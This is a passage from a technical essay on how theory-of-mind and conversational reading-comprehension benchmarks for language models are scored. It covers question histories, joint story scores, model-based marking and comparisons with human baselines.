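| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) |
| People | 2 of 8 (25.0%) | 2 of 8 (25.0%) |

These scores are much lower than the models' text-only averages over all text-complete stories, which were 93.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 87.5% for GPT-5.4. The ranking within the category is also unstable, since adding pictures, which should be unnecessary here, halved Claude Opus 4.7's score and put GPT-5.4 first.

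The human score is even less reliable. Eight volunteers filled in questionnaires of 36 stories each, and only half of the questionnaires left out the unnecessary pictures. Each questionnaire had two stories of this type, so the text-only score comes from eight attempts, apparently by four people. The 95% confidence interval for two successes in eight attempts is about 3% to 65%, even before accounting for each person having made two of the attempts. The models' scores of 47.6% and 57.1% are both within that interval, so we can't conclude from this that the models reason better than people about second-order beliefs.

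A story score of 25% can also occur when people often understand why Leo is surprised. Someone who answers each of five questions correctly 76% of the time, independently, will get all five right in about 25% of stories. One participant failed the toy-shop story on the fourth question because they read a plain fact carelessly and replied that they weren't sure whether Mom had bought a robot or nothing. Other participants gave explanations too brief to count as correct, a problem that van Duijn and colleagues also suspected in the children's typed answers.

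### Marking an explanation

With open-ended questions, a model can't pick the right answer from a list. When You and colleagues added seven answer options to their questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 35.2% to 89.2% on questions that require every layer of belief, although GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. Scores on CoMMET's open-ended questions therefore shouldn't be compared with multiple-choice scores.

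The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good explanation. For the last toy-shop question, Chen and colleagues accept an answer if it says that Leo didn't expect the robot and doesn't claim that he knew his mother hadn't heard. "He thought the robots were sold out" seems to meet both conditions but doesn't mention what Leo thinks his mother believes. Longer explanations also give a model more chances to add the false claim and fail.

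Chen and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers after comparing three models' marks on over 2,500 answers to text-complete stories. Each pair of models agreed about 97% of the time. Two people then reviewed 89 "why" answers on which the models had disagreed. Gemini's marks matched theirs on 73 and were wrong on the rest, nearly a fifth. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the answers on which all three models agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also makes the common mistake about Leo when it takes the test itself. It is given the correct answer when it marks, which should help, but its marks are probably least reliable on stories with two "why" questions.

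### Recovering after a correction

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a model got the next question right after getting one wrong and receiving feedback. Adding up their results for seven models across all types of story gives 72 recoveries in 87 cases on the text-complete stories without pictures, and 95 in 216 on stories that required pictures. GPT-5.4 recovered in five of five cases on the first set and 13 of 27 on the second.

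Those counts don't show how much the feedback helped. A model that usually gets 90% of such questions right would get most of the next ones right even without feedback. To measure the benefit, an experimenter would have to leave the wrong answer uncorrected in some runs and compare the results.

A more basic problem is that a correction can contain the answer to the next question. In the toy-shop story, a model that is wrong about what Mom thinks gets most of the explanation it needs for the question about her apology. A model that got the first question right gets only the shorter confirmation, so the weaker model gets more help. The weaker model's answer about the apology then measures whether it can use an explanation of Mom's belief rather than whether it can work out that belief.

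Some corrections give the outcome without the reason. In an item from the original booklet, a father can see a small and a medium cookie but not the large one on a high shelf, and his daughter asks for "the big cookie". Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the large one. When the experimenters told them that he packed the medium one and asked why, the models gave a made-up reason, that the large one might be too big for a snack, and did not take into account what the father could see.

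To test whether the content of the feedback matters, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o only that its answer was wrong. On stories that require pictures, it then recovered in 23 of 36 cases. For the original feedback, the paper reports both 12 and 17 of 37. The shorter message therefore worked at least as well in this sample, perhaps because it led the model to reconsider the story instead of explaining away a fact in the feedback. But if a question has only two possible answers, telling the model that its answer is wrong also reveals the right one.

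For the story scores, corrections make no difference at all. A model that receives one has already given a wrong answer and lost the story, however well it does afterwards. Confirmations do matter. A model that guesses "the race car" learns that its guess was right, and can rely on it for the rest of the story. With two questions, and leaving out the parts of the story for simplicity, the probability of a correct story is

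$$P(A_1 = A_1^*) \times P(A_2 = A_2^* \mid A_1^*, \text{confirmation}).$$

The second factor is measured with a history of correct answers that the model is told are correct. To the extent that this confirmation helps, CoMMET's story scores are higher than they would be if the history contained the model's own answers without feedback. The scores are also a poor guide to how a model copes with its own mistakes.

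### The missing comparison

Neither the Leiden group nor Chen and colleagues asked the same second-order question with and without the questions that normally come before it. This would be easy to do with the toy-shop story. One run would use the procedure above, and another would give the model all four parts at once and ask only why Leo is surprised. A third run should present the story in parts with the earlier questions but no feedback, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the confirmations.

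No published experiment seems to have tested a language model on the same second-order belief question both alone and after the first-order question. The SimpleToM reminder experiment made a similar comparison, but only for questions that depend on one character's knowledge.

Research on people is relevant to whether earlier questions affect later answers, but doesn't settle it. Coull and colleagues compared children who did and didn't get an extra question before the second-order one, but the extra question was also about second-order ignorance. Wilson and colleagues compared adults who got a fifth-order question alone with adults who worked up to it, but also changed the incentives and instructions. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, first-order answers made up 51% of the responses to one type of story and 57% to the other, but every child had already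 answered the first-order question.

You et al. asked people all their questions in one fixed order, which creates a similar problem. Participants answered 31.7% of the hard second-order questions correctly, then 58.3% of the third-order ones. Easier control questions followed all five hard questions about a story, and the same people scored 76.7% on the second-order controls. They may have understood the story better by then, but the controls were designed to allow shortcuts, which alone could explain the rise.

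A proper test would need many more stories than the Leiden tests or this category of CoMMET provide. Suppose asking the first-order question beforehand raises a model's second-order accuracy from 60% to 70%. An experimenter who used different stories in the two conditions would need about 350 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Using the same stories in both conditions would usually require fewer, and this is simple with a model because it has no memory of the first attempt in a fresh context. Half of the stories should have different first-order and second-order answers, so that a model that just repeats its first answer loses as much accuracy on those stories as it gains on the rest.

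## Correct or self-made history: conversational reading comprehension

The question "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is?" makes sense without the earlier questions, so an experimenter can omit them. In conversational reading comprehension, the experimenter usually can't, because later questions refer back to earlier ones. The experimenter still has to decide which answers go into the history, and several studies have measured how much that decision matters.

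*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains about 8,000 conversations about short passages, averaging 15 questions each. One passage is about Jessica, who is turning 80 and expecting a visit from her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The questioner asks whether Jessica planned to have any visitors (yes), then how many (three), and then just "Who?" The answer is Annie, Melanie and Josh, but nobody could know that from only the passage and the last question.

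Reddy and colleagues tested how much people depend on the history by picking 300 questions of one or two words and varying how many earlier questions and answers people saw. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. People scored 19.9 with no history, 79.8 with the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with the whole conversation. These short questions were the most likely to need a history. In a separate sample of 150 questions, about 30% did not refer back to the conversation.

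*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) is a similar benchmark of about 98,000 questions, but the person asking could not see the text. The researchers' best system scored 51.8 without the history and 60.6 with the last two turns. They supplied this history by marking the earlier answers in the passage and giving the system the number of the current turn. They left out the wording of the earlier questions because adding it had not helped in early trials. The next answer usually lies close to the last one, so the system may have gained mainly by learning where to look. A history can therefore raise a score without helping a system understand the question.

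### What a rewritten question gives away

One way to ask such questions alone is to rewrite them to make sense without the conversation. In *Can You Unpack That?*, Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber had crowdworkers do this for 40,527 questions from QuAC. In one conversation, about the singer Anna Vissi, the first answer is that she married the composer Nikos Karvelas, and the second is that she gave birth to her daughter Sofia.

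| Original question | Rewritten question | What the rewriting gives away |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 1983? | What happened to Anna Vissi in 1983? | Nothing beyond the topic |
| Did they have any children? | Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together? | Who "they" are, which comes from the first answer |
| Did she have any other children? | Did Anna Vissi have any other children than her daughter Sofia? | The answer to the second question |

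The third rewritten question has to mention Sofia, because "other" means nothing without her. For questions with words like "who else" or "another", Elgohary and colleagues required the workers to add a phrase such as "other than" or "besides" and fill in what it referred to. Such a question therefore contains part of the correct-answer history, so a model that receives it still has some information from the earlier answers.

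The extra information can also mislead a system. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the cricketer Mohammad Amir went on to any other notable matches. The crowdworker's version added "besides on 9 November 2009". A system given the original wording correctly answered with a match against Australia in 2010, but with the longer wording it picked a tour of Sri Lanka later in 2009.

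Most questions about beliefs need no rewriting, but the "Why?" in the Leiden group's false-belief tests does. A self-contained version, such as "Why does Sally think Anne went to the fountain?", contains the answer to the preceding belief question.

### Scoring with answers the system never gave

CoQA and QuAC both used conversation histories containing the correct answers to earlier questions, and the practice carried over to the evaluation of large language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, picks one question at random from each QuAC conversation and includes at least two earlier questions in the prompt, with their answers from the dataset.

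In use, a system's conversation history contains its own answers rather than the correct ones. To find out whether this matters, Li and colleagues had people question four systems about 100 passages from QuAC, producing 1,446 conversations and 15,059 questions. In each conversation, the questioner asked between 8 and 12 questions without seeing the passage. Afterwards the questioner read the passage and marked the answers, and two more people checked them. Li and colleagues then scored the same systems automatically on QuAC's own questions, once with the correct answers as history and once with the system's own.

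| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Own-answer history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own-answer history, repaired questions (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversations, marked by people (accuracy) | 82.6% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

All four systems lost between 6 and 16 points when the history contained their own answers instead of the correct ones. Only the rankings in the last row can be compared with those in the other rows, not the scores, because people accept correct answers that the reference answers don't cover, and because people talking to a system asked more open questions, which were easier. GraphFlow ranked above BERT with correct-answer histories, but below it in both the human evaluation and the automatic evaluation with own-answer histories.

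This is the main evidence that testing with correct-answer histories can rank models wrongly, but it is weaker than it looks. The human scores for BERT and GraphFlow differ by only 1.6 points, which is not quite statistically significant even if we treat every question as independent. The ranking reversed because GraphFlow was bad at recognising questions that the passage doesn't answer. It caught 59% of them with correct-answer histories, but only 33% with its own answers. On questions that did have an answer, people rated GraphFlow well above BERT (83.2% against 75.9%), as the correct-answer scores had suggested.

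### When a wrong answer spoils the next question

Some of the points lost with own-answer histories are not the system's fault. Somebody wrote each QuAC question in response to a particular answer, and if the system answers differently, the next question may no longer fit. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid in this way. They sorted these into three groups:

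- In 44%, a word no longer referred to anything. Asked for a band's first song, the system found no answer, and the next question was "How did it fare?"
- In 39%, the question no longer followed from the conversation, for example because it mentioned an illness that the system's previous answer had left out.
- In 17%, the correct answer itself changed. A question about what happened after "this change in crew" has a different answer if the system has just described a different change.

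This can happen even when the system answers correctly. In over a third of the cases in the first group, it had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

To fix this, Li and colleagues used a program that works out what words like "he" and "it" refer to. They ran it on each question twice, once with the correct answers in the history and once with the system's own. If the results differed, they replaced the word with the name it had originally stood for. Among the automatic methods, this one agreed best with people's judgments for most pairs of systems. But when they compared two systems passage by passage, it matched people's choice of the better system less than 70% of the time.

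The repair hardly changed the scores, as the table shows, but it fixed too few questions to show that invalid questions don't matter. About 10% of all questions contain words that no longer refer to anything. The program detected roughly 72% of invalid questions, and 68% of its rewrites were good, so it properly fixed only about 5% of all questions. We therefore can't say how much of the loss comes from questions that no longer make sense and how much from systems being misled by their own mistakes.

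This problem mostly disappears for stories like the one about the milk. The question about Anne makes sense and has the same answer whatever a model has said about Sally. Histories made of the model's own answers are therefore easier to interpret in tests of belief than in the benchmarks where researchers first argued for them.

### Do errors breed errors?

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids invalid questions, because "add these numbers" makes sense whatever the earlier total was. It showed that models without built-in reasoning make more errors when the record contains more wrong totals.

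When every earlier total in the record was correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record does not explain their decline. Smaller models got worse even with a correct record, so both the length and the errors reduced their accuracy.

One attempted remedy, telling models to check their previous total before continuing, gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled up their context and they later did worse. Deleting the older turns, a deliberate use of context fragmentation, worked much better because the latest total is all that a model needs from the past. A model answering questions about a story needs only the story from the past, so asking each question alone would protect it in the same way.

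Whether it needs protecting is less clear. Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a version where each turn asked only for the number assigned to a word, with no running total to keep. Accuracy stayed near perfect over many turns. Questions about separate facts in a story resemble these lookups more than they resemble a running total. But the models made so few mistakes that this experiment doesn't show how a wrong answer would affect the next lookup. A test with wrong answers planted in the lookup version is still missing. A story also usually has only three to five questions, so errors have far less room to build up than they do over a hundred turns.

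Wrong totals had not affected the Qwen3 thinking models. Sinha and colleagues also read these models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers. That would explain why wrong answers did no harm, but it also suggests that correct ones might not help much. If reasoning models treat questions about a story the same way, they should score about the same whether the questions are asked alone or in sequence.

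### When the information itself arrives in pieces

The best-known result on conversations with models like today's is a much larger drop. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split instructions for six kinds of task, such as programming and school mathematics, into pieces. In one problem, the user first says that a friend sold a house and asks how much profit he made, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value one message at a time. A second model played the user in over 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

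On average, the models scored 39% lower when they got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the problem. Even splitting an instruction into two pieces lowered scores. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest, losing 36% and 39%.

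The trouble seems to start when a model answers too early, guessing at missing details and then keeping those guesses when the real details arrive. On programming and mathematics, the average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that the models' answers grew longer with each attempt, as if they were patching an old answer instead of starting again.

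None of this should happen when the model has the full story from the start, because it has nothing to guess and each question has its own answer. Laban and colleagues tested something closer to that case by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Neither model did worse than with the whole document, because the new sentences didn't require changes to the earlier ones. The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how asking story questions in sequence affects scores. Even in CoMMET, which delivers its stories in parts, the model can answer each question from the parts it already has.

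Another of their experiments is more relevant. After a conversation had failed, the simulated user told the model that its solutions were wrong, repeated all the pieces in one message and asked it to try again. The model then had all the information it needed, along with a history of its own mistakes. Across four tasks, GPT-4o solved 59.1% of the problems without this last message and 76.6% with it, so it solved about 43% of the problems it had previously failed. With the full instruction in a fresh context, it solved 93.0%. It should therefore have solved at least 83% of the previously failed problems in a fresh context, even if they included every problem it missed there. The failed attempts apparently hurt its performance considerably, though these were attempts at the same problem, not answers to different questions.

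The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones and found a much smaller difference. They took ordinary requests from a chat benchmark and put up to seven related requests, with responses, before each. Every request made sense alone, so the models never needed the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 judged each response against one that an older model, GPT-4, had written without any history.

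| | Win rate without history | Win rate with history | Wins against its own response without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |

The last column compares each model with itself, so 50% would mean that the history made no difference. The judge found GPT-5 Chat's responses clearly worse with a history, and GPT-5.2's only slightly worse. These percentages measure which response the judge preferred, not how often a model was wrong. The first two columns are corrected for response length, but the last one is not, so a model that avoids repeating what it has already covered may lose some comparisons there simply because its response is shorter.

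GPT-4 wrote all the earlier responses in this test, so the history is neither a correct-answer history nor an own-answer history. Every model gets the same context, but models aren't tested on histories that contain their own mistakes. When Graf and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write the responses instead, the scores of six versions of a small open model changed by at most about two points. The quality of a history thus seems to matter little when it isn't needed to answer the question. It could matter more for questions about a story, which can build on each other. If having any history at all also lowers scores slightly, a sequence of story questions can raise a score only if its benefit is larger than that loss.

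### Which history for which purpose

A correct-answer history is better for testing whether a model can take one particular step, such as getting from Sally's belief to Anne's belief about it, because every model then starts from the same point. With own-answer histories, a model that is bad at first-order questions would also look worse at the second-order step, even if it could take that step from a correct answer. The result should appear next to the score for the first question, because a model that can take the second step but not the first won't reach the correct second answer when it has to rely on its own first answer.

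For a whole chain of questions, the answer depends on the score. If a story counts only when every answer is correct, both histories give the same result. Until a model makes its first mistake, its own answers are the correct answers, and after that mistake the story is lost anyway. With $n$ questions about a story $S$, the probability of getting them all right is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(A_k = A_k^* \mid S, Q_1, A_1^*, \ldots, Q_{k-1}, A_{k-1}^*, Q_k),$$

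which contains only correct-answer histories. In the invented example with 90% and 80%, this gives the same story score of 72% either way. Strictly, the model's correct answers must also have the same wording as the benchmark's, which is easy to ensure with multiple-choice questions. In QuAC it holds only roughly. Choi and colleagues reported that their best system matched human quality on every question in about 5% of the conversations, and letting it continue from its own answers would probably have changed that figure much less than it changes the average score.

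An average over all the questions depends on whether the history contains correct answers or the model's own, because it includes answers that come after a mistake. If the aim is to predict how a model will do in use, the history should contain the model's own answers, as Li and colleagues argue. The experimenter then has to check that each question still makes sense after a wrong answer, or write questions that make sense whatever the earlier answers were.

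When a model is compared with people, it should have the same kind of history they had. For this purpose, the case against correct-answer histories is weaker than Li and colleagues' results suggest, because the human scores for CoQA and QuAC come from people who saw the correct answers. In CoQA, each person answered a question and saw the original answer before going on to the next question. In a pilot, showing the original answers raised the human score by 5.4%, perhaps partly because people learned how those answers were worded. People answering QuAC's questions also saw the original answer each time. They scored 80.8, about 13 points above ExCorD with a correct-answer history and about 20 points above ExCorD with a history of its own answers. The 20-point comparison is unfair to ExCorD because the people never had to continue from an uncorrected mistake.

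Choi and colleagues also found that people agreed with each other as well late in a conversation as early on, while the systems got worse. This doesn't show that errors don't build up for people, because they were given the right answer after every question.

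## Benchmarks that ask questions alone and score them together

A researcher can ask each question in a fresh context and still score the answers about each story as a set. A whole set is harder to get right by luck than a single answer. But this method scores answers from separate contexts as if one test-taker had given them all in one sitting.

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) did this with ToMi, which they introduced in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. The neural networks they tested take a story and one question as input, so they answered each question alone. A story counts as correct only if all six answers about it are correct. For the milk story in which Sally does not see the move, the six questions would be:

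| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge |
| Where is the milk now? | pantry |
| Where does Sally think it is? | fridge |
| Where does Anne think it is? | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | fridge |
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks it is? | fridge |

Suppose a model ignores what the characters know and answers every question about beliefs with the milk's real location. It gets three of these six questions right but no credit for the story. If Sally stays in the kitchen and watches, the same model gets all six right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of story, it would answer 75% of the questions correctly and have a story score of 50%. The story score is a better sign that the model ignores what characters know, but the model still gets credit for every story in which beliefs match the facts.

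### From separate scores to a joint score

Suppose a model gets the first-order question right in 90% of stories and the second-order question right in 60%, each asked alone. It can't get both right in more than 60% of stories. It misses the first question in 10% and the second in 40%, so it misses at least one in no more than 50%, and must get both right in at least 50%. If the errors are independent, the joint score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. For $n$ questions with accuracies $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the joint score $J$ lies within

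$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - p_k)\right) \le J \le \min_k p_k.$$

The range widens quickly. Five questions at 90% each allow any story score from 50% to 90%, with 59% if the errors are independent.

When the model answers in separate contexts, we can also work out what moves the score within that range. Let $p_1(S)$ and $p_2(S)$ be the model's chances of answering the two questions about story $S$ correctly. Neither answer can affect the other, so its chance of getting both right is the product of the two. Averaged over all stories, this gives

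$$J = \bar{p}_1 \, \bar{p}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2).$$

The covariance is positive when the stories that are hard for one question are also hard for the other. If the model's chances are 100% and 90% on the easy half of the stories, and 80% and 30% on the hard half, its averages are 90% and 60% as before, but its joint score is 57%. The extra three points come entirely from differences between stories, because the model answered each question alone and could not make one answer agree with another.

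A low joint score is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a benchmark asks a model whether Sally saw the move and where she thinks the milk is. The model interprets the story correctly in 70% of runs, and its answers always follow from its interpretation. It would get both questions right 70% of the time in a single context but only 49% of the time in separate contexts, even though no run would contain a contradiction. Another model, asked each question separately, might always answer that Sally saw the move and always answer that she thinks the milk is still in the fridge. Its two answers would conflict in every pair of runs.

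Asking each question several times in fresh contexts would distinguish the two cases, because the first model's answers would vary and the second's wouldn't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends repeated sampling to make scores more precise, so evaluators who follow it may not need to collect extra data.

### Must the lower-order answers be right too?

*HI-TOM*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2023), introduced a version of the story score for questions that build on each other. Each story has five questions, ranging from where an object really is (order zero) to a fourth-order belief. Under "joint accuracy", an answer counts only if it and all the lower-order answers for that story are correct. They argue that a model can reason properly about a higher-order belief only if it can reason about the lower-order ones.

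In June 2023, GPT-4's ordinary accuracy was 58% without written reasoning and 60% with it. Its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at the fourth order. Joint accuracy would fall even if every order were equally hard, because each order adds another answer that has to be right. A model with 80% accuracy at every order and independent errors would have joint accuracies of 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33% from order zero to order four. But the higher orders were also harder, since He and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy declined steeply too. Saxena and colleagues reported only overall accuracy when they reused the benchmark in 2026, so their scores of under 50% for Llama-3.1-8B don't show how many orders the model could get through without a mistake.

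The reason for the rule is also open to question. In the milk story, Sally sees the move through the window, and Anne doesn't know that Sally saw it. A reader who overlooks the window will wrongly say that Sally thinks the milk is in the fridge, but may correctly say that Anne thinks Sally thinks it is there. The second answer could rest on good reasoning about Anne, who doesn't know about the window either, but joint accuracy gives no credit for it.

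A model can also sometimes satisfy the rule with a shortcut. In 30.9% of the benchmark's second-order questions, the correct answer is the same as for the first-order question, so a model that always got first-order beliefs right and repeated its answers for the second-order questions would pass both in those stories. GPT-4 seems to have done something like this, since 72.4% of its second-order answers matched its first-order ones.

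Whether that was copying depends on how the experimenters asked the questions. He and colleagues describe a model picking the best answer from a list of options, which suggests one question per prompt, but their main text doesn't say so outright. If GPT-4 got each question alone, it had no earlier answer to copy and must have treated the second-order question as a first-order one.

### Right answers that rest on wrong steps

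Researchers can count such answers separately instead of denying them credit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* for DynToM, a benchmark with 71 questions about each series of five scenes. GPT-4o scored 64.0% overall, and people scored 77.7%. The researchers then grouped each question with the questions it depends on and sorted GPT-4o's answers about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions into four types. For example, a question about whether John's belief changed between two scenes depends on questions about what he believed in each, which a model should know to answer it.

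| Steps | Final answer | Name in the paper | Share of GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | Fully correct | 13–17% |
| All right | Wrong | Local error | 13–18% |
| At least one wrong | Right | Restoration error | 8–16% |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Full error | 50–58% |

Based on these ranges, between 32% and 55% of GPT-4o's correct final answers came with at least one wrong step. Xiao and colleagues take such answers as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But the steps mattered, since GPT-4o got the final question right in 42% to 57% of the cases where it had every step right, and in only 12% to 24% of the cases where it had a step wrong.

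A right answer after a wrong step can also have less serious causes. A model may detect that John's mood has improved but fail to pick the right description from a long list of similar ones. The experimenters also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, so GPT-4o might have got the same step right on another attempt.

These shares also don't fit GPT-4o's scores elsewhere in the paper. It identified a character's belief in a single scene 80.9% of the time, so it should have got both scenes right in at least 62% of pairs. But it got every step right in at most 35% of the groups. The groups must contain harder steps than the paper's example suggests, or come from different data. Either way, we can't tell which steps GPT-4o got wrong when it reached the right answer.

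DynToM probably asks its questions in batches rather than alone. The paper doesn't give the number of questions per prompt, but the prompt has a slot for "questions" after the story and tells the model to label each answer with a question ID. In a batch, some questions would give away the answers to others. "Why does the belief of Angela Hwang change from scenario 1 to scenario 2?" reveals that her belief changed, which is part of what another question asks. A model could use that hint to answer the question about the change correctly without having understood the individual scenes.

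### FANToM and its human baseline

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, tested whether models answer consistently when several questions depend on the same piece of knowledge. The benchmark has 256 conversations in which characters leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The model gets these questions, among others:

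| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey doesn't know the breed |
| Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David and Sally |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David and Sally |

The belief question has a free-answer form and a two-option form. The other two questions also have two forms each, one of which is a yes-or-no question about each character. The score called "All" requires correct answers to all six types except the free-answer belief question.

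Kim and colleagues state explicitly that they gave the model each question separately with the conversation, so it answered each one without seeing the others. This was sensible because the third question contains a fact that the model has to find for itself to answer the second.

The table shows scores on the shorter version of the conversations.

| | People | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step |
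|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two options | 93.8% | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| List who can answer | 90.6% | 37.8% | 51.1% |
| List who has the information | 90.6% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| All | 87.5% | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The same version of GPT-4 scored 4.1% on "All" when the researchers retested it in October 2023. Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model they had trained on the benchmark, scored 53.7%.

Kim and colleagues describe some of the models' successes as "illusory" because the models failed other questions that require the same reasoning. But most of GPT-4's gap to people comes from its low scores on individual question types. On the questions about who can answer, it got both the list and the yes-or-no versions right in only 28.6% of cases, so "All" could hardly have been higher than that even if its errors had coincided perfectly. On the questions about who has the information, it got both right in 29.0%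 of cases. If these two results and the belief question had been independent, "All" would have been about 6%, half the actual 12.3%. Since GPT-4 answered in separate contexts, "All" was probably higher because some conversations were easier than others.

The paper also measures consistency more directly by comparing, for each character, a model's answers about who can answer a question with its answers about who has the information. GPT-4's answers agreed 66.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the form of the questions. Models tended to include too many characters when asked for a list, but were more likely to answer "no" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether a character knew something.

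The human score comes from a different procedure. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets of questions, with a single student answering each set. They got three questions per set, because the researchers considered yes-or-no questions redundant for someone who had already listed the characters. This assumes that people answer consistently, which is what the benchmark tests in models.

The students made eight errors, two on beliefs and three on each kind of list, but these fell in only four of the 32 sets. If the errors had been independent, their joint score would have been about 77% instead of 87.5%. They may well have answered every question in a set from one understanding of the conversation, which was either right or wrong. They could also have remembered their first list and repeated it, since the correct list is the same for both questions. Their score therefore benefits from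 access to their own earlier answers, which the models never had.

This matters more now that models are closer to the human score. In a 2026 re-run with 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. A language model marked the answers in the re-run, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2023, but the different marking can't explain most of the rise from 12.3%.

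GPT-5.5 is still 20 points below the students, a gap that chance would not easily produce even with only 32 human sets. But half of that gap would disappear if the students' errors had been independent, and the students also had fewer questions to get right. At least one answer in the key is doubtful too. A character, Collin, greets Nina as if she were Elena, who had heard him describe a family tradition. According to the key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

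A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.5 the students' three questions in sequence, with its own answers kept in the context. The question that reveals the fact should come last.

### Can we assume that a model is consistent?

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests designed for people rely on an assumption that may not hold for models. We expect a person who can predict what somebody will do to use that prediction when deciding how to act, so a test of people can stop at the prediction. A model needs separate tests for making the prediction, which the paper calls "literal" theory of mind, and for acting on it, which the paper calls "functional" theory of mind.

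Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. If the partner always plays rock, playing paper every time earns one point per round, while playing all three moves equally often earns nothing on average. Llama-2-70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it earned 0.97 points per round less than the best possible play, which is about as bad as picking moves at random.

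The experimenters asked for predictions and moves with different prompts, so context fragmentation could have caused the gap. They tested this by having another model, Mixtral, make a prediction first and then choose its move with the prediction in the prompt. Mixtral still fell 0.64 points per round short of the best play, which is within the range of 0.54 to 0.88 for prompts without a prediction. It would have fallen only 0.12 points short if it had always chosen the best reply to its own predictions. Having the prediction in the context was not enough in this game, whereas a similar reminder in SimpleToM helped strong chat models a great deal.

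Riemer and colleagues answer several objections, including that playing all three moves equally often is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. They accept that such strategies are best in a closed system where every agent is an AI, but not when a model has to deal with people or with AI agents that don't play optimally. Against a partner that always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy wins fewer points than it could. Another objection is that "broken" is too strong a word, since prediction is still one part of theory of mind. They reply that good predictions can give a dangerously misleading impression of a model that people trust to act. They accept that prediction may be enough when a person only wants advice and makes the decision.

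Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Against the same kind of partner, it played almost perfectly, falling 0.07 points per round short, but predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves. They count this as further evidence that one ability doesn't imply the other. It also means that the original complaint, that models predict well but act badly, doesn't apply to every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the complaint about language models in general, but the experiments covered only open models from early 2025 or before and can't support so broad a claim.

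For story benchmarks, the argument is a good reason not to infer from one correct answer that a model has understood the whole story. Riemer and colleagues cite FANToM as a similar finding. But a joint score from isolated questions can't show whether a model would be consistent within one context, because each question is asked in a separate context. When an assistant discusses a story with someone over several turns, its earlier answers, right or wrong, may make its later ones consistent with them.

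### How many independent observations?

The covariance between questions about the same story also affects how precisely a benchmark measures average accuracy. Suppose each story has $m$ questions, and the scores on any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of the average score is then

$$1 + (m - 1)r$$

times what it would be if all the scores were independent. With five questions per story and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and 500 questions about 100 stories are worth only about 167 independent ones.

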